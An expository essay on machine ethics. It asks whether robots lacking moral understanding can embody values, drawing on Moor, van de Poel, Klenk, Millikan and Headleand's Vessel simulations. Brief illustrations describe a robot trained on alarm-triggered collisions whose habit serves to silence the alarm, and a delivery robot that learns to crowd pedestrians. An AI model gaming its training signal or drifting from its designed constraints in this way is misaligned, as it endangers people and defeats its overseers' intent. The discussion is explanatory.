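# Whether robots without moral understanding can embody ethical values

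## The question and the terms it turns on

Machine ethics is a field, shared between philosophy and computer science, that studies how machines themselves might act well or badly, as distinct from how people use them. One of its questions is whether a robot that understands nothing about ethics can still embody an ethical value. The question applies even to ordinary equipment, such as a factory arm that lifts car parts from one bench to another. A light sensor covers the floor around the arm and cuts the power to the motors when a person steps into that area. The manufacturer might advertise that the arm "embodies respect for safety". The arm has no notion of a person or an injury, which raises the question of what the claim would have to mean to be true.

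On the most modest reading, the designers built a value into the arm. They chose the sensor and the cut-off to prevent injuries, and the arm hurts fewer people as a result. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel's account of embodied value has two similar conditions, one about what a thing is for and one about what its proper use brings about. Some people reject even this reading because they hold that values belong only to the people who make and use technology.

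To say that the arm has the value is a further claim. A person who values safety does many things because of it: she slows down on a wet floor, reports a broken guard and objects when a manager wants to skip an inspection. The arm does only one thing, and if an electrician crossed two wires so that the motors started whenever someone walked in, nothing in the arm would resist the change.

Saying that the arm judges morally is a stronger claim still. Moral judgment means considering an action right or wrong based on reasons, such as considering it wrong to hit someone because of the pain it would cause. A machine can produce an output that matches the correct verdict without doing this. Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. For example, ten years without an accident would be good evidence that the designers built safety into the arm, but no evidence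 that the arm judges anything.

### Controllers, norms and understanding

A robot's control architecture is the arrangement of sensing, computation and motor commands that determines what the robot does next. In the factory arm, it consists of the sensor, a stored sequence of movements, and a circuit that gives the sensor's signal priority over the sequence. The ethicist Wallach writes in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that the control architecture keeps a robot's actions within safe limits, and that the values programmed into it are largely those of the engineers or the companies that employ them. An action constraint is a part of the controller that forbids, requires or lowers the ranking of an action when certain inputs are present. The arm's constraint forbids all movement while someone is in the area. A delivery robot might have a softer constraint that lowers the score of routes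 near people without excluding them.

A value is something that people think worth protecting or promoting, such as safety. A norm is a standard by which something counts as correct or incorrect, such as "do not move while a person is within reach". Norms can be moral standards or standards for working correctly, and it matters which kind a robot has breached. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, give the example of a toaster that electrocutes the person who switches it on. The toaster has malfunctioned, so it has breached a standard for working correctly rather than a moral one.

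Moral understanding is harder to define. It means grasping why an action is right or wrong well enough to apply the reasons to a new case. Suppose the factory arm has come down on a worker's hand. The sensor detects a person and the motors stay off, so the hand stays trapped. Anyone who grasped why the arm should stop near people would see that it should now lift.

The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy thought a machine could act well without moral understanding. In an online exchange about *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), by the philosopher of cognitive science Colin Allen, Dancy argued that a machine could pick out the most appropriate act in a situation without having the concept of appropriateness or any principles. He thought people manage without principles too. For example, he held that there are no general criteria of negligence, yet competent jurors can tell, case by case, whether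 someone was negligent. Allen agreed with much of this. He suggested that ethical theories may serve mainly to assess actions afterwards, and need not supply the reasons people act on in the moment.

If they are right, the lack of moral principles in a robot's program does not by itself show that the robot cannot judge. But Dancy also stressed that the selection takes a lot of skill, since slight differences between two situations can change what is appropriate. The arm responds the same way to every person, whether or not the person is trapped.

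### Conforming to a rule and following it

A driver stuck behind a tractor passes through a village at 25 miles an hour. The limit is 30, but she has not seen the sign. Her driving conforms to the rule. If she had seen the sign and slowed down because of it, she would also have been following the rule. A speed camera could not detect the difference, which would show only once the tractor turned off and she could drive faster.

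A lorry with a speed limiter is the mechanical counterpart. The limiter reduces the fuel supply above the set speed, so the lorry conforms more dependably than most drivers do, but the limit doesn't function as a reason anywhere in the lorry. The engineer who looked up the limit and set the device accordingly did follow a rule, and the modest claim about the factory arm can be put the same way.

People can also follow a rule without conforming to it. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues imagine someone so bad at arithmetic that she always chooses the wrong act by the standards of utilitarianism, which requires the act with the best total outcome. They argue that she may still be a utilitarian, provided she is trying to apply the theory. A pocket calculator gets its sums right every time, but they think it is hardly capable of explicitly ethical agency. So success is neither necessary nor sufficient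 for following a rule. Philosophers since Wittgenstein have disputed what is necessary, even for human beings.

Part of the answer seems to be that the follower has some state that is *about* the rule. Philosophers call this property intentionality and distinguish two forms. Suppose the arm's engineers name a variable in its software "person present". The variable switches to 1 whenever anything breaks the light beam, even a falling box. It is about persons only because the engineers use it that way, and if they renamed it "box present", the arm would run as before. Its intentionality is derived, meaning that it depends on how designers or users interpret it. A worker's fear that the arm will hit her is about the arm whether or not anybody interprets it, and on the usual view its intentionality is original.

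John Searle argued that running a program can never give a machine the original kind. Daniel Dennett doubted that the distinction is fundamental, since natural selection designed human brains much as engineers design machines. Dennett also described the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The philosopher Moor notes in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that computer users do this constantly, as when they explain that a word processor changed a spelling because it "believes" another one is correct. Moor adds that people can use such talk purely to predict behaviour. "The arm thinks someone is there" may therefore be a good prediction of what the arm will do, whether or not the arm has any thoughts.

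### From Asimov to machine ethics

Fiction introduced a wide public to the idea that a machine might have ethical safeguards built in. As Waldrop (1987) recounts in *A Question of Responsibility*, Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers, and in 1940 he began writing about robots as engineered products. Their brains had three built-in laws, in order of priority: do not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm, obey human orders, and preserve yourself.

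The science writer Waldrop concluded that real intelligent machines will embody values, assumptions and purposes whether or not their programmers consciously intend it, so people ought to think explicitly about what those values are. He proposed a theory and practice of "machine ethics" for this purpose. He uses "embody" more loosely than van de Poel, who holds that a machine embodies a value only if it was designed for that value.

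Researchers took up the name in the 2000s. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) agreed that designers had long embedded values in their products without noticing. They did not think more attentive engineers would be enough, because hundreds of people contribute to a complex machine and often none of them can predict what it will do in a new situation. The machines would need some capacity of their own to assess their options. Allen and colleagues deferred the question of whether a machine could be genuinely ethical, and described the engineering task as getting artificial agents to act "as if they were moral agents".

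### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Most writers in the field still use Moor's classification, which sorts machines by how ethics enters into what they do. An *ethical impact agent* is a machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples include a digital watch that helps its owner be on time and the robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of children as riders. The impact may be bad, or may change over time. An unaltered program that stores years as two digits can do useful work through 1999 and cause trouble from 2000 onwards.

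*Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into their design. The factory arm is one. Moor's own examples include cockpit devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground or another aircraft is approaching. He also includes cash machines, which check the customer's funds and limit daily withdrawals, though later authors have disputed whether they belong in this class. He writes of a "built-in virtue" in such machines and allows that they can also have built-in vices, as when a virus configures a home computer to send spam.

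An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor had to turn to fiction for examples and chose Asimov's robots. He also imagined a relief robot that would decide whom to help first after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina. He wrote that these agents act *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it, which is close to the difference between following a rule and conforming to it.

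*Full ethical agents* make ethical judgments across a wide range of situations and can often justify them. They also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

One machine can belong to several of these classes. In an earlier version of the argument, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) also allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. He described explicit agents as having general principles "or at least" acting as if they had them. This is a significant concession, because a machine that only acts as if it had principles may do no more than conform to them.

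Moor defended his position with an analogy to chess. A chess program has no consciousness, but it plays well because it receives the relevant information and processes it properly, and he saw no reason why ethics should demand more. The analogy is weaker than he needed, because ethics has no clear result that anyone can check, as a chess game does. Moor partly acknowledged this. Because people disagree about ethical questions, he thought the most convincing test of a robot would be the justifications it could offer for its decisions, rather than how often those decisions agreed with human ones.

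### Operational and functional morality

Wallach and Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines*, instead distinguished operational from functional morality. According to Wallach in *The Conscience Of The Machine*, a machine is operationally moral to the extent that its designers can predict every situation it will meet and build in the right response. Once they can no longer predict how it will behave with new inputs, it needs functional morality, which means it must itself process a range of moral considerations in choosing what to do. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* points out that operational morality is continuous with ordinary safety engineering, such as keeping a robot from bumping into walls.

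The distinction rests on two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity, which the magazine Yale Scientific illustrates with household objects. Autonomy is what a device has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity reflects the inputs it can use in making decisions. A hammer has neither. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace. The factory arm ranks a little above the thermostat because the presence of a person matters morally in a way that room temperature usually does not, even though the arm's sensor detects only a broken beam.

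### One machine, several classes

Because there are two classification schemes, each read in several ways, authors have placed the same machine in different classes. One example is a program that receives a table of possible outcomes, each with a number for its utility, and calculates which course of action scores highest. Müller (2020), summarising Moor's classification in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the use of formal methods to estimate utility as an example of an explicit ethical agent. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues call the program implicit, and would do so even if it inferred the numbers itself, so long as it had no autonomy in drawing the inference.

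They differ because they have replaced Moor's criterion. They say an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it is unable to violate it. For explicit agency, they require that some theory of which actions are ethical predicts the agent's behaviour better than any known rival theory, and that nobody can guarantee the agent will always choose one of those actions. For example, a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase is an implicit agent if the manufacturer can prove that it will never push the child down the stairs. It is an explicit agent if there is no such proof but it generally avoids pushing the child by weighing the consequences.

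Under this definition, a cleaner that weighed the consequences so reliably that its maker could guarantee its behaviour would no longer count as explicit, an odd result that they accept. They prefer the definition on practical grounds, because Moor's criterion requires inspecting the machine's internal logic and many artificial agents are too opaque for that. This objection is serious when the controller is a large neural network, but it has little force when the controller is a few dozen lines of code that anyone can read.

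The other distinction has also shifted in meaning. Müller uses "operational" for ethics that people program into a machine and "functional" for ethics that the machine develops itself. A hand-written program that weighs several moral considerations in situations its programmers did not foresee would be functionally moral in Wallach's sense but only operationally moral in Müller's. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the "weaker" ethical agents in the lower part of Moor's scale are not agents at all. Outside philosophy, Czyszczoń (2025) examines whether the four categories are still useful to regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

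In *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, Torrance suggested a way to proceed without answering the question. He described a conservative view, that robots are tools and can never belong to the moral community, and a radical view, that they may come to have responsibilities of their own. He argued that even people who hold the conservative view should want a "paraethics", a set of quasi-moral expectations about how robots treat people and how people treat robots. To show how this could work, he distinguished moral producers, which have duties, from moral consumers, to which others have duties. Chickens may be consumers without being producers. A battlefield robot with no feelings might be a producer but not a consumer, if it makes decisions that we would hold a human soldier responsible for.

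Müller is doubtful about the whole middle ground. He warns that weak versions of machine ethics risk reducing "having an ethics" to something nobody would normally consider sufficient, while strong versions may describe machines that do not exist. The prefix in Torrance's term "paraethical" partly supports him. The factory arm can fully meet a paraethical expectation, but so can a lift whose doors reopen when they touch a passenger's hand, and few people would say the lift has an ethics.

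## Dikes, knives and pacemakers: when a designed object embodies a value

Engineers made lift doors reopen on contact to protect passengers' hands, and the doors do protect them, though a lift may have no ethics of its own. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes think an object embodies a value if its designers intended it to serve that value and it does. They set out this definition in a 2014 chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. They started from Value Sensitive Design, an approach in which engineers consider moral values systematically while they design a product. The approach assumes that designers can put values into products, which defenders of the value-neutrality thesis, such as Joseph Pitt in the same book, deny.

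According to the definition, an object embodies a value if its designed properties have the potential to achieve or contribute to that value, in appropriate circumstances, because its designers made it for that value. The word "because" connects a condition about design to a condition about use. Suppose a toymaker adds a rubber coating to stop children choking. The coating doesn't work as intended, but it happens to taste bitter, so children keep the toy out of their mouths. The toymaker designed the toy for safety and it makes children safer, but it does not embody safety, since the design doesn't explain the result.

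A sea dike meets both conditions for embodying safety. Engineers build dikes to protect people from flooding, they follow design requirements and legal standards based on safety, and a sound dike does keep people safe. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because its makers designed it to cut bread. Cutting bread may help someone eat well, but the knife does not embody health either, because its makers did not design it to promote health. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody the patient's well-being because it fails to improve it, even though its designers meant it to. Van de Poel and Kroes remark that people might still admire such designers' intentions, though not their skill.

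On this definition, the factory arm embodies safety if its engineers fitted the light sensor to prevent injuries. If they fitted it only to protect the motors from collisions, the arm does not embody worker safety, even if it prevents just as many injuries.

An object can embody a value that is not part of its function. A chemical plant exists to make chemicals, but it embodies safety if engineers successfully designed it to make accidents unlikely. Objects can also embody disvalues. Langdon Winner claimed that the city builder Robert Moses made the overpasses on Long Island's parkways unusually low for racist reasons. Buses could not pass under them, so people without a car, many of them Black, could not easily reach the beaches. Other scholars dispute the story. Van de Poel and Kroes think that if it is true, the overpasses embody racism, although their function was only to carry one road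 over another.

### Intended, embodied and realized value

Many philosophers hold that if something is valuable, there is a reason to respond to it positively, for instance by admiring it, protecting it or using it with care. But a reason to treat an object well shows that the object is valuable only if the reason comes from the object itself. If a woman promises to give her neighbour a bicycle tomorrow, she has a reason to guard it against thieves. That reason comes from her promise, and she would have it even if the bicycle were worthless. Philosophers call this the "wrong kind of reasons" problem.

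The problem affects two obvious ways of deciding which values a machine has. One is to look at the intended value, which is what its designers aimed at. Good intentions are a reason to think well of the designers, but the machine may still be useless. The other is to look at the realized value, which is what using the machine actually brings about. In Van de Poel's example, a self-driving car causes a fatal accident. This would not show that the car was unsafe, because the accident may have resulted from misuse or a freak combination of events. The realized value also can't be observed until the machine is in operation, which is too late for an inspector who has to approve it first.

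Embodied value lies between the two. It is the value that the designers intended and that people will realize if they use the object properly. To define proper use, van de Poel and Kroes borrow the idea of a use plan, which describes how to use an object to achieve certain goals. Drivers are supposed to slow down at a speed bump, so a driver who speeds up because he enjoys the jolt isn't responding properly. The proper response would be different on a racing track, where a bump may be there to test the drivers' skill.

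Whether an object embodies a value then depends largely on who writes its use plan. Van de Poel and Kroes acknowledge that designers could embody a value in an object merely by defining its proper use in an eccentric or unrealistic way. For example, a manufacturer could write in a robot's manual that everyone must stay in another room, and then claim that the robot embodies safety. They think designers are responsible for anticipating how people will really use the object.

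The three terms help identify what has gone wrong. Suppose workers keep getting hurt by the factory arm. If they have taped over the sensor to save time, the arm may still embody safety, and the solution is to change how people use it. If the sensor misses people in dark clothing, the embodied value differs from the intended one, and the engineers need to change the design. If the arm stops so often that workers hurry and injure themselves elsewhere, the designers may have to reconsider their aim.

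A sceptic could accept all this and still say that people value a dike only as a means to safety. Van de Poel and Kroes cannot simply agree, because they doubt that instrumental value is a real value. A knife's usefulness for cutting gives people a reason to use it only if they already have a reason to cut something. Van de Poel and Kroes hold that an object can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things, as a ring may be because it belonged to someone's mother. For a dike, the relevant relation is to its designers' purpose. They argue that the dike's function of preventing floods is hard to distinguish from the value of safety. By contrast, a hygrometer's function is only to measure humidity, even if a museum uses it to protect paintings.

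This argument depends a good deal on how one describes a dike's function. "Holding back water" is as accurate as "keeping people safe", and it mentions no value. The design standards support their view better, because anyone explaining why a dike is as high as it is would have to mention the people who live behind it.

### Whether the designer's intention matters

The definition has a less comfortable result for recommender systems, which choose articles, videos or products for each user. Suppose such a system keeps showing people what they already agree with and they end up in filter bubbles, although its designers only wanted to serve their customers. By this definition, the system does not embody untruth or disrespect, because its designers did not aim at either.

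Van de Poel admits that this might seem mistaken, but replies that once a harm occurs systematically, designers can no longer excuse it as unintended. They are then obliged to redesign the system for the opposite value, and until they do, it fails to embody a value that it should embody. This sensibly holds designers responsible. But it also means that a machine can do serious and predictable harm without embodying any disvalue, so a robot that embodies no bad values may still be dangerous to work beside.

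The philosopher Michael Klenk proposed leaving out the designer's intention when deciding which values an object embodies. He argued that intentions are hard to discover from an object. A designer may have chosen wood for one part to save money, to buy locally or to make it pleasant to touch. If intentions determined values, a manufacturer could copy a prototype exactly but with different aims, and the two objects would embody different values although nobody could tell them apart. Klenk also objected that a value fixed at the design stage could not change when people found new uses for the object, such as playing religious sermons on portable cassette players.

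Klenk's alternative relies on affordances, a concept from the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is a possibility for action that an object offers to someone in particular circumstances. A chair affords sitting to an adult, though perhaps not to a toddler who cannot climb onto it. For Klenk, an object embodies a positive value if there is reason to respond positively to an ability it affords people, and a negative value if there is reason to respond negatively. An assault rifle embodies a negative value because it makes killing easy. An affordance does not depend on anyone using it, so a rifle left on an uninhabited planet would still afford shooting.

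Van de Poel replied that objects would then embody too many values. People can misuse almost anything, so if every possible misuse counted, even the bread knife would embody killing. Klenk anticipated a version of this problem and illustrated it with a comic film in which a murderer spends years killing his victim with a spoon. He suggested grading affordances by how many people would gain the ability, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances would be. The spoon would then have little or no negative value. Klenk added that a rifle in outer space would keep its affordance but plausibly lose its value, because space is not a normal place to use one.

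The knife is a harder case for Klenk than the spoon. Almost any adult in an ordinary kitchen could badly injure someone with a kitchen knife at the first attempt. Klenk could say that the knife's usefulness for preparing food outweighs this, but it would still embody both values to some degree, which van de Poel wanted to avoid. Some people may find that acceptable, since parents do keep knives away from small children.

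Van de Poel can also answer part of the objection about change. He regards an object as a physical structure and a use plan, so people who work out a new use and pass it on have redesigned the object, even if they have not altered it physically. The community that adopted cassette players for sermons may therefore have given them a new embodied value. Klenk allows that design documents sometimes reveal hidden intentions. These are easier to find for safety equipment, because its manufacturers usually have to write down which hazards each part is supposed to prevent.

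### Machines that adapt

Van de Poel later extended the definition to artificial agents, by which he means computer systems and robots that act with some autonomy, interact with their surroundings and, unlike a dike, adapt to them. He holds that such agents can embody values because people design them. He argues that it would be a category mistake to say that a human being embodies a value, since nobody designed her. An artificial agent, unlike a human, can neither have values nor embed them in things. On his view, then, a robot's embodying safety does not support the claim that the robot has safety as a value of its own.

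Rules also work differently for people and for artificial agents. Dutch drivers keep to the right because they know the rule, expect others to follow it and might otherwise be fined, but they could decide to break it. Van de Poel calls the counterpart in a machine a "technical norm", a rule in computer code that regulates how artificial agents behave. It works through physical causes, not through anyone's expectations or intentions. Designers can therefore write norms that artificial agents always follow, which is hardly possible with people. They can also write norms that permit exceptions, so that the agent weighs a norm against other considerations.

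The factory arm's rule against moving while someone is in the area is a technical norm in this sense if the arm's software contains it. Van de Poel applies the same two conditions to technical norms: a norm embodies a value if the human designers made it for that value and if carrying it out promotes the value. A norm that the agents learn from their surroundings, or that emerges from their interactions, would not embody a value merely because it turned out to be beneficial.

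Van de Poel sorts artificial agents using Moor's classes. Ethical impact agents embody no values, because nobody designed them for their ethical effects. Implicit ethical agents do embody values, because their designers built them to respect certain values and they do so when people use them properly. They need not represent those values. Explicit ethical agents are either built top-down, from an ethical theory or a set of values, or learn their ethics bottom-up, from experience. Top-down agents typically embody some values from the start, while bottom-up agents initially embody none and may learn disvalues as easily as values.

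The last point needs some qualification, because engineers who train a robot to be gentle may choose the examples and rewards for exactly that purpose. If the robot becomes gentle because of their choices, it seems to satisfy the definition at the end of training, even though nobody wrote a rule about gentleness. Van de Poel's word "initially" allows for this. The case would be different if the engineers had only given the robot a general ability to learn and it had become gentle because it happened to live with gentle people.

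An agent that can adapt can also lose a value. Van de Poel says that an agent "disembodies" a value when it changes itself so that it no longer promotes the value under normal circumstances. For example, designers might build a delivery robot to keep well away from pedestrians and let it adjust its routes to save time. Over several months, the robot might learn that people step aside when it comes close, and so come closer. No one has altered its program or misused it, but it no longer embodies consideration for pedestrians. This differs from the case of the factory arm with crossed wires, in which an electrician made the change.

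Designers can guard against disembodying by restricting what the agent may change, or by monitoring it and redesigning it when necessary. Van de Poel suggests making some technical norms unalterable. He also thinks that explicit ethical agents might be easier to protect, since designers can more easily shield a value from revision if the machine represents it. But he warns that this would depend on the quality of the machine's ethical theory, and philosophers do not agree on one. A simple machine, such as a factory arm with a fixed circuit, cannot reason about safety but has the advantage that it cannot learn to become unsafe.

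### Values that arise in use

Other critics reject the idea that designers insert values into machines. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, argue that values are things people consider important, and that their meaning changes over time. Respect for persons, for example, had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to think it required doctors to get patients' informed consent before using them in experiments. Johnson and Verdicchio think it makes little sense to look for something so changeable and social in a string of zeros and ones. In their view, values and technology are "co-produced", meaning each shapes the other as people build machines, use them and argue about them.

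Johnson and Verdicchio give the example of an experiment by Lambrecht and Tucker with an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering. The advertisement was meant to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it on a social network. The network's algorithm held an auction for each user's attention, and advertisers of consumer products were willing to pay more to reach young women, so it cost more to show them the job advertisement. According to Johnson and Verdicchio, the gender bias arose from the code together with the advertisers' budgets and social stereotypes about who buys things, and was not in the code itself.

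Johnson and Verdicchio also discuss Tay, a Microsoft program that learned to write from the messages people sent it on Twitter. Internet trolls coordinated to feed it abuse, and Microsoft shut it down within a day because it was publishing racist and antisemitic messages. Johnson and Verdicchio think it may be appropriate to call Tay racist, but only if "Tay" includes the people who taught it. They add that the episode also influenced people, by giving them a new idea of what racism could be.

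Some of this criticism is weaker than it appears. Van de Poel and Kroes hold that embodied value depends on an object's relation to human purposes, and they never claimed that it is a physical ingredient of the object. Van de Poel's account of AI systems also includes the people and institutions around the machine. He would also agree that the advertising algorithm embodies no gender bias, since nobody designed it to be biased.

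Johnson and Verdicchio disagree with Van de Poel mainly about whose description of a machine determines which value it embodies. Their example is Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. Its designers may say that it embodies the defence of Israeli lives, while others see it as a tool of hegemony. Van de Poel can treat the designers' purpose as decisive, provided that the system achieves it. Johnson and Verdicchio see no reason to privilege one group's description. They also ask what happens to the embedded value when Hamas finds a tactic that gets missiles through. They suggest it would be odd to say Hamas had removed the value, since nobody had altered the system.

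Van de Poel's answer to the last question is that the system still embodies the value if it works in the circumstances it was built for, and the attack only prevents people from realizing the value. This answer weakens the longer the attackers keep using the new tactic. If the circumstances the system was built for never return, it embodies a value that nobody can realize. Something similar could happen to the factory arm if the company moved it to a hall too dusty for its light sensor to work.

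### Moral entities without moral agency

Deborah Johnson had earlier argued in *Computer systems* that computers are not moral agents but are still morally relevant, as moral entities. She starts from a standard philosophical account of action with five conditions: the agent has mental states, including an intention to act; an outward, bodily event occurs; the mental states cause that event; the event has an effect on the world; and the effect falls on someone who can be harmed or helped.

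Machines meet most of these conditions easily. When a worker breaks the light beam, a change in the factory arm's circuit stops the arm, and the worker is better off. The arm lacks the intention. Johnson denies that computers have mental states. She argues that even if people chose to describe them as having some, computers would not have intentions that arise from freedom, because a deployed machine behaves from necessity, as a falling rock does.

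Unlike the rock, the machine is there because someone meant it to do something. Johnson concludes that computers have a kind of intentionality, which comes from their designers and contributes to what users do with them. Van de Poel says that artificial agents have no intentionality, but he means that they do not form intentions, and Johnson does not claim that they do. The intentionality she attributes to computers is derived, in the sense introduced earlier.

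She therefore wants moral evaluation to cover the designer, the machine and the user together. If the factory arm injures someone, it makes sense to examine the circuit as well as the engineer and the operator, because the circuit's design may have made the injury likely. Examining the circuit does not mean blaming it. Her argument rests on the premise that human beings act freely in a way that machines cannot. Someone who thinks that human actions also result from physical causes would ask why such causes rule out agency in machines but not in humans.

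### When a constraint malfunctions

The arm can get things wrong even if it has no intentions. If a relay, an electrically operated switch, sticks and the motors keep running after someone has broken the beam, any engineer would say that the safety circuit had failed. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's notion of proper function explains how this is possible. Roughly, an effect is a thing's proper function if the thing is a copy of earlier things that had that effect, and the effect helps explain why the copies exist. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, so only pumping is the heart's proper function.

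A thing's proper function depends on its history, not on what it can do now. A diseased heart that can no longer pump is still supposed to pump, which is why it counts as diseased. On Millikan's view, even the first device of its kind can have a proper function, derived from the purposes of the people who made it. A boulder that happens to shelter a mountain hut from falling rocks protects people as well as a barrier would, but if it rolls away, it has not malfunctioned, because it was not there to protect anyone.

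Millikan's view of function fills a gap in the account of embodied value. Van de Poel and Kroes hold that a badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, because it doesn't promote it. They also hold that an object has a function only if its designers intended that function and the object can perform it. Taken strictly, this means that a pacemaker that could never steady a heartbeat lacks that function, so it is hard to say what it failed to do. On Millikan's view, it has the function but fails to perform it. Klenk's affordances provide no standard for this kind of failure, since a safety circuit with a stuck relay just affords less protection than one that works.

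Millikan's concept of proper function also covers constraints that nobody wrote. Suppose a robot tries many ways of moving, and a training procedure keeps those that lead to fewer collisions. The robot ends up slowing down near corners. If the procedure kept this habit because it prevented collisions, then preventing collisions is arguably its proper function, and the habit malfunctions if it stops preventing them. But the function depends on what the training selected for. If the procedure counted only collisions that set off an alarm, the habit's function may be to keep the alarm silent, even if the engineers meant to prevent all collisions.

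So a constraint can be subject to a norm without understanding anything. To test whether this functional norm is also a moral one, we can look for cases where violating it is morally good or meeting it is morally bad. In Winner's version of the Long Island story, if a builder had accidentally made an overpass high enough for buses, it would have been defective by Moses's standard, but the defect would have been morally welcome. When the factory arm keeps a worker's hand trapped, its constraint is working exactly as the engineers specified, but the result is morally bad.

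The functional norm is therefore a standard for whether the object works correctly. The engineers may still have chosen it out of concern for the workers, and van de Poel and Kroes describe this moral origin when they say that an object embodies a value. But the moral reasons for the standard apply to people. A technician replaces a stuck relay and does not reproach it. If the relay stuck because a manager cancelled the inspections to save money, the workers would have good reason to reproach the manager.

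## Wired reactions that look ethical: Headleand's simulated Vessels

The factory arm's safety circuit interrupts movements that come from a stored sequence. Some robots have no stored sequence and instead run on a reactive controller, which links sensors to motors directly, without planning or an internal model of the world. If such a robot seems kind or selfish, deliberation can't be the explanation.

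### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of such machines in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. They were thought experiments inspired by structures he had seen in animal brains. The simplest has one light sensor and one motor, and moves forward when a light is straight ahead. The next has two sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, each with its own motor. The more light a sensor receives, the faster its motor turns.

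If a lamp stands ahead and to the left of this vehicle, the left sensor receives more light. When each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the left wheel spins faster and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp, a behaviour Braitenberg called fear. When the wires cross, the right wheel spins faster and the vehicle turns towards the lamp, speeding up as it gets closer, a behaviour he called aggression.

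In the next two vehicles, light slows the motors instead. If each sensor slows the motor on its own side, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and stops near it, which Braitenberg called love. If the wires cross, the vehicle turns away and wanders off, as if exploring.

The names are tempting because an animal that moved in these ways might well be frightened or angry. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, cites the vehicles to show how minimal mechanisms tempt people to describe them in psychological terms. Braitenberg thought it was easier to invent a machine than to work out from its behaviour what was inside, and that people who tried to work it out usually guessed at something too complicated.

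The roboticist Rodney Brooks developed the engineering counterpart in the 1980s. His "subsumption architecture" layers simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, and higher layers can override lower ones. Brooks thought a robot could often do without an internal map because it could keep checking its surroundings. He suggested that all natural intelligence might work reactively. When critics objected that his robots were modelled on insects, he replied that the evolutionary step from insects to humans was relatively small.

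### The Two Lights experiment

Christopher Headleand applied these ideas to ethics in his doctoral thesis at Bangor University, *Simulating Ethical Behaviour in Virtual Characters* (2016). Many ethical theories seem to require an agent to predict the consequences of its actions, which is difficult for a machine with limited information. Headleand avoided this problem by using agents that predict nothing, which he called Vessels. He wanted to find the simplest mechanism that could exhibit ethical behaviour. He described the Vessels in terms of wires and motors, but they were computer simulations.

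The experiment takes its name from a light in the environment and a light on the Vessel. Vessels run on solar power and can recharge only near a white lamp, which Headleand calls a resource. Away from the lamp, their batteries slowly run down. The light on top of each Vessel displays a welfare score, from blue for pleasure to red for pain. Being near a lamp raises the score, as does a battery that is more than half full. A low battery or a bump from another Vessel lowers it.

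The egoist is the simplest type. Each of its two light sensors slows the motor on its own side, so it drives to the nearest lamp and stops there. Braitenberg called this wiring "love". It looks like egoism in Headleand's simulation because the space around a lamp is limited, so a parked Vessel can block others that need to charge.

The hedonist also has bump sensors on all four sides. It moves forward when another Vessel hits it from behind, turns away when hit from the left or right, and reverses when hit from the front. Headleand added these connections so that the Vessel would avoid pain, but moving forward when pushed from behind also made it look courteous. The hedonists also seemed to form social classes. Early arrivals sat still beside the lamp, while latecomers circled and jostled at the edge. When a latecomer pushed its way in, it became calm and the Vessel it had displaced became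 restless.

The utilitarian also has a colour sensor, which Headleand calls an empathy sensor. Red light from the Vessels around it speeds up its motors, and blue light slows them down. A Vessel beside a lamp therefore tends to drive off when its neighbours are doing badly, making room for them. When there was only one lamp, the utilitarians took turns beside it. Headleand compares them to emperor penguins rotating through a huddle to keep warm.

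A shield keeps the altruist's own light from reaching its colour sensor, so its own welfare no longer affects its behaviour. In the simulation, Headleand also made it ignore any neighbour whose welfare was above zero.

The utilitarian responds to the weighted average welfare of all Vessels within five units, including itself. A Vessel at distance *d* has a weight of 1 − *d*/5, so the utilitarian's own weight is 1. Suppose its welfare is 0.8 and a neighbour one unit away has a welfare of −0.5. The neighbour's weight is 0.8, so the average is (0.8 − 0.4)/1.8, or about 0.22, which is on the blue side and slows the motors. With two such neighbours the average is 0, and with three it is about −0.12, which is on the red side and speeds the motors up. For an altruist in the same position, the average would be −0.5 with just one such neighbour.

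### Which Vessels survived

Headleand placed 15 Vessels of the same type in a square world 26 units across. He ran each type 200 times with one lamp, 200 times with two and 200 times with three. Each run lasted 10,000 time steps, and a Vessel counted as dead when its battery ran out. The table shows the average number of survivors.

| Type | One lamp | Two lamps | Three lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 7.2 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
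| Hedonist | 10.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| Utilitarian | 11.5 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Altruist | 4.9 | 6.3 | 7.4 |

Headleand concludes that a community seems more likely to survive if its members value their neighbours, but not at their own expense. The utilitarians' results fit this description. However, the hedonists came second without any sensor for their neighbours' welfare, so their success probably has more to do with avoiding traffic jams than with valuing their neighbours. Their advantage over the egoists comes from their bump sensors. Two hedonists that meet head-on back away, whereas two egoists stay stuck until their batteries run out. These jams may also be why two extra lamps saved fewer than two more egoists on average.

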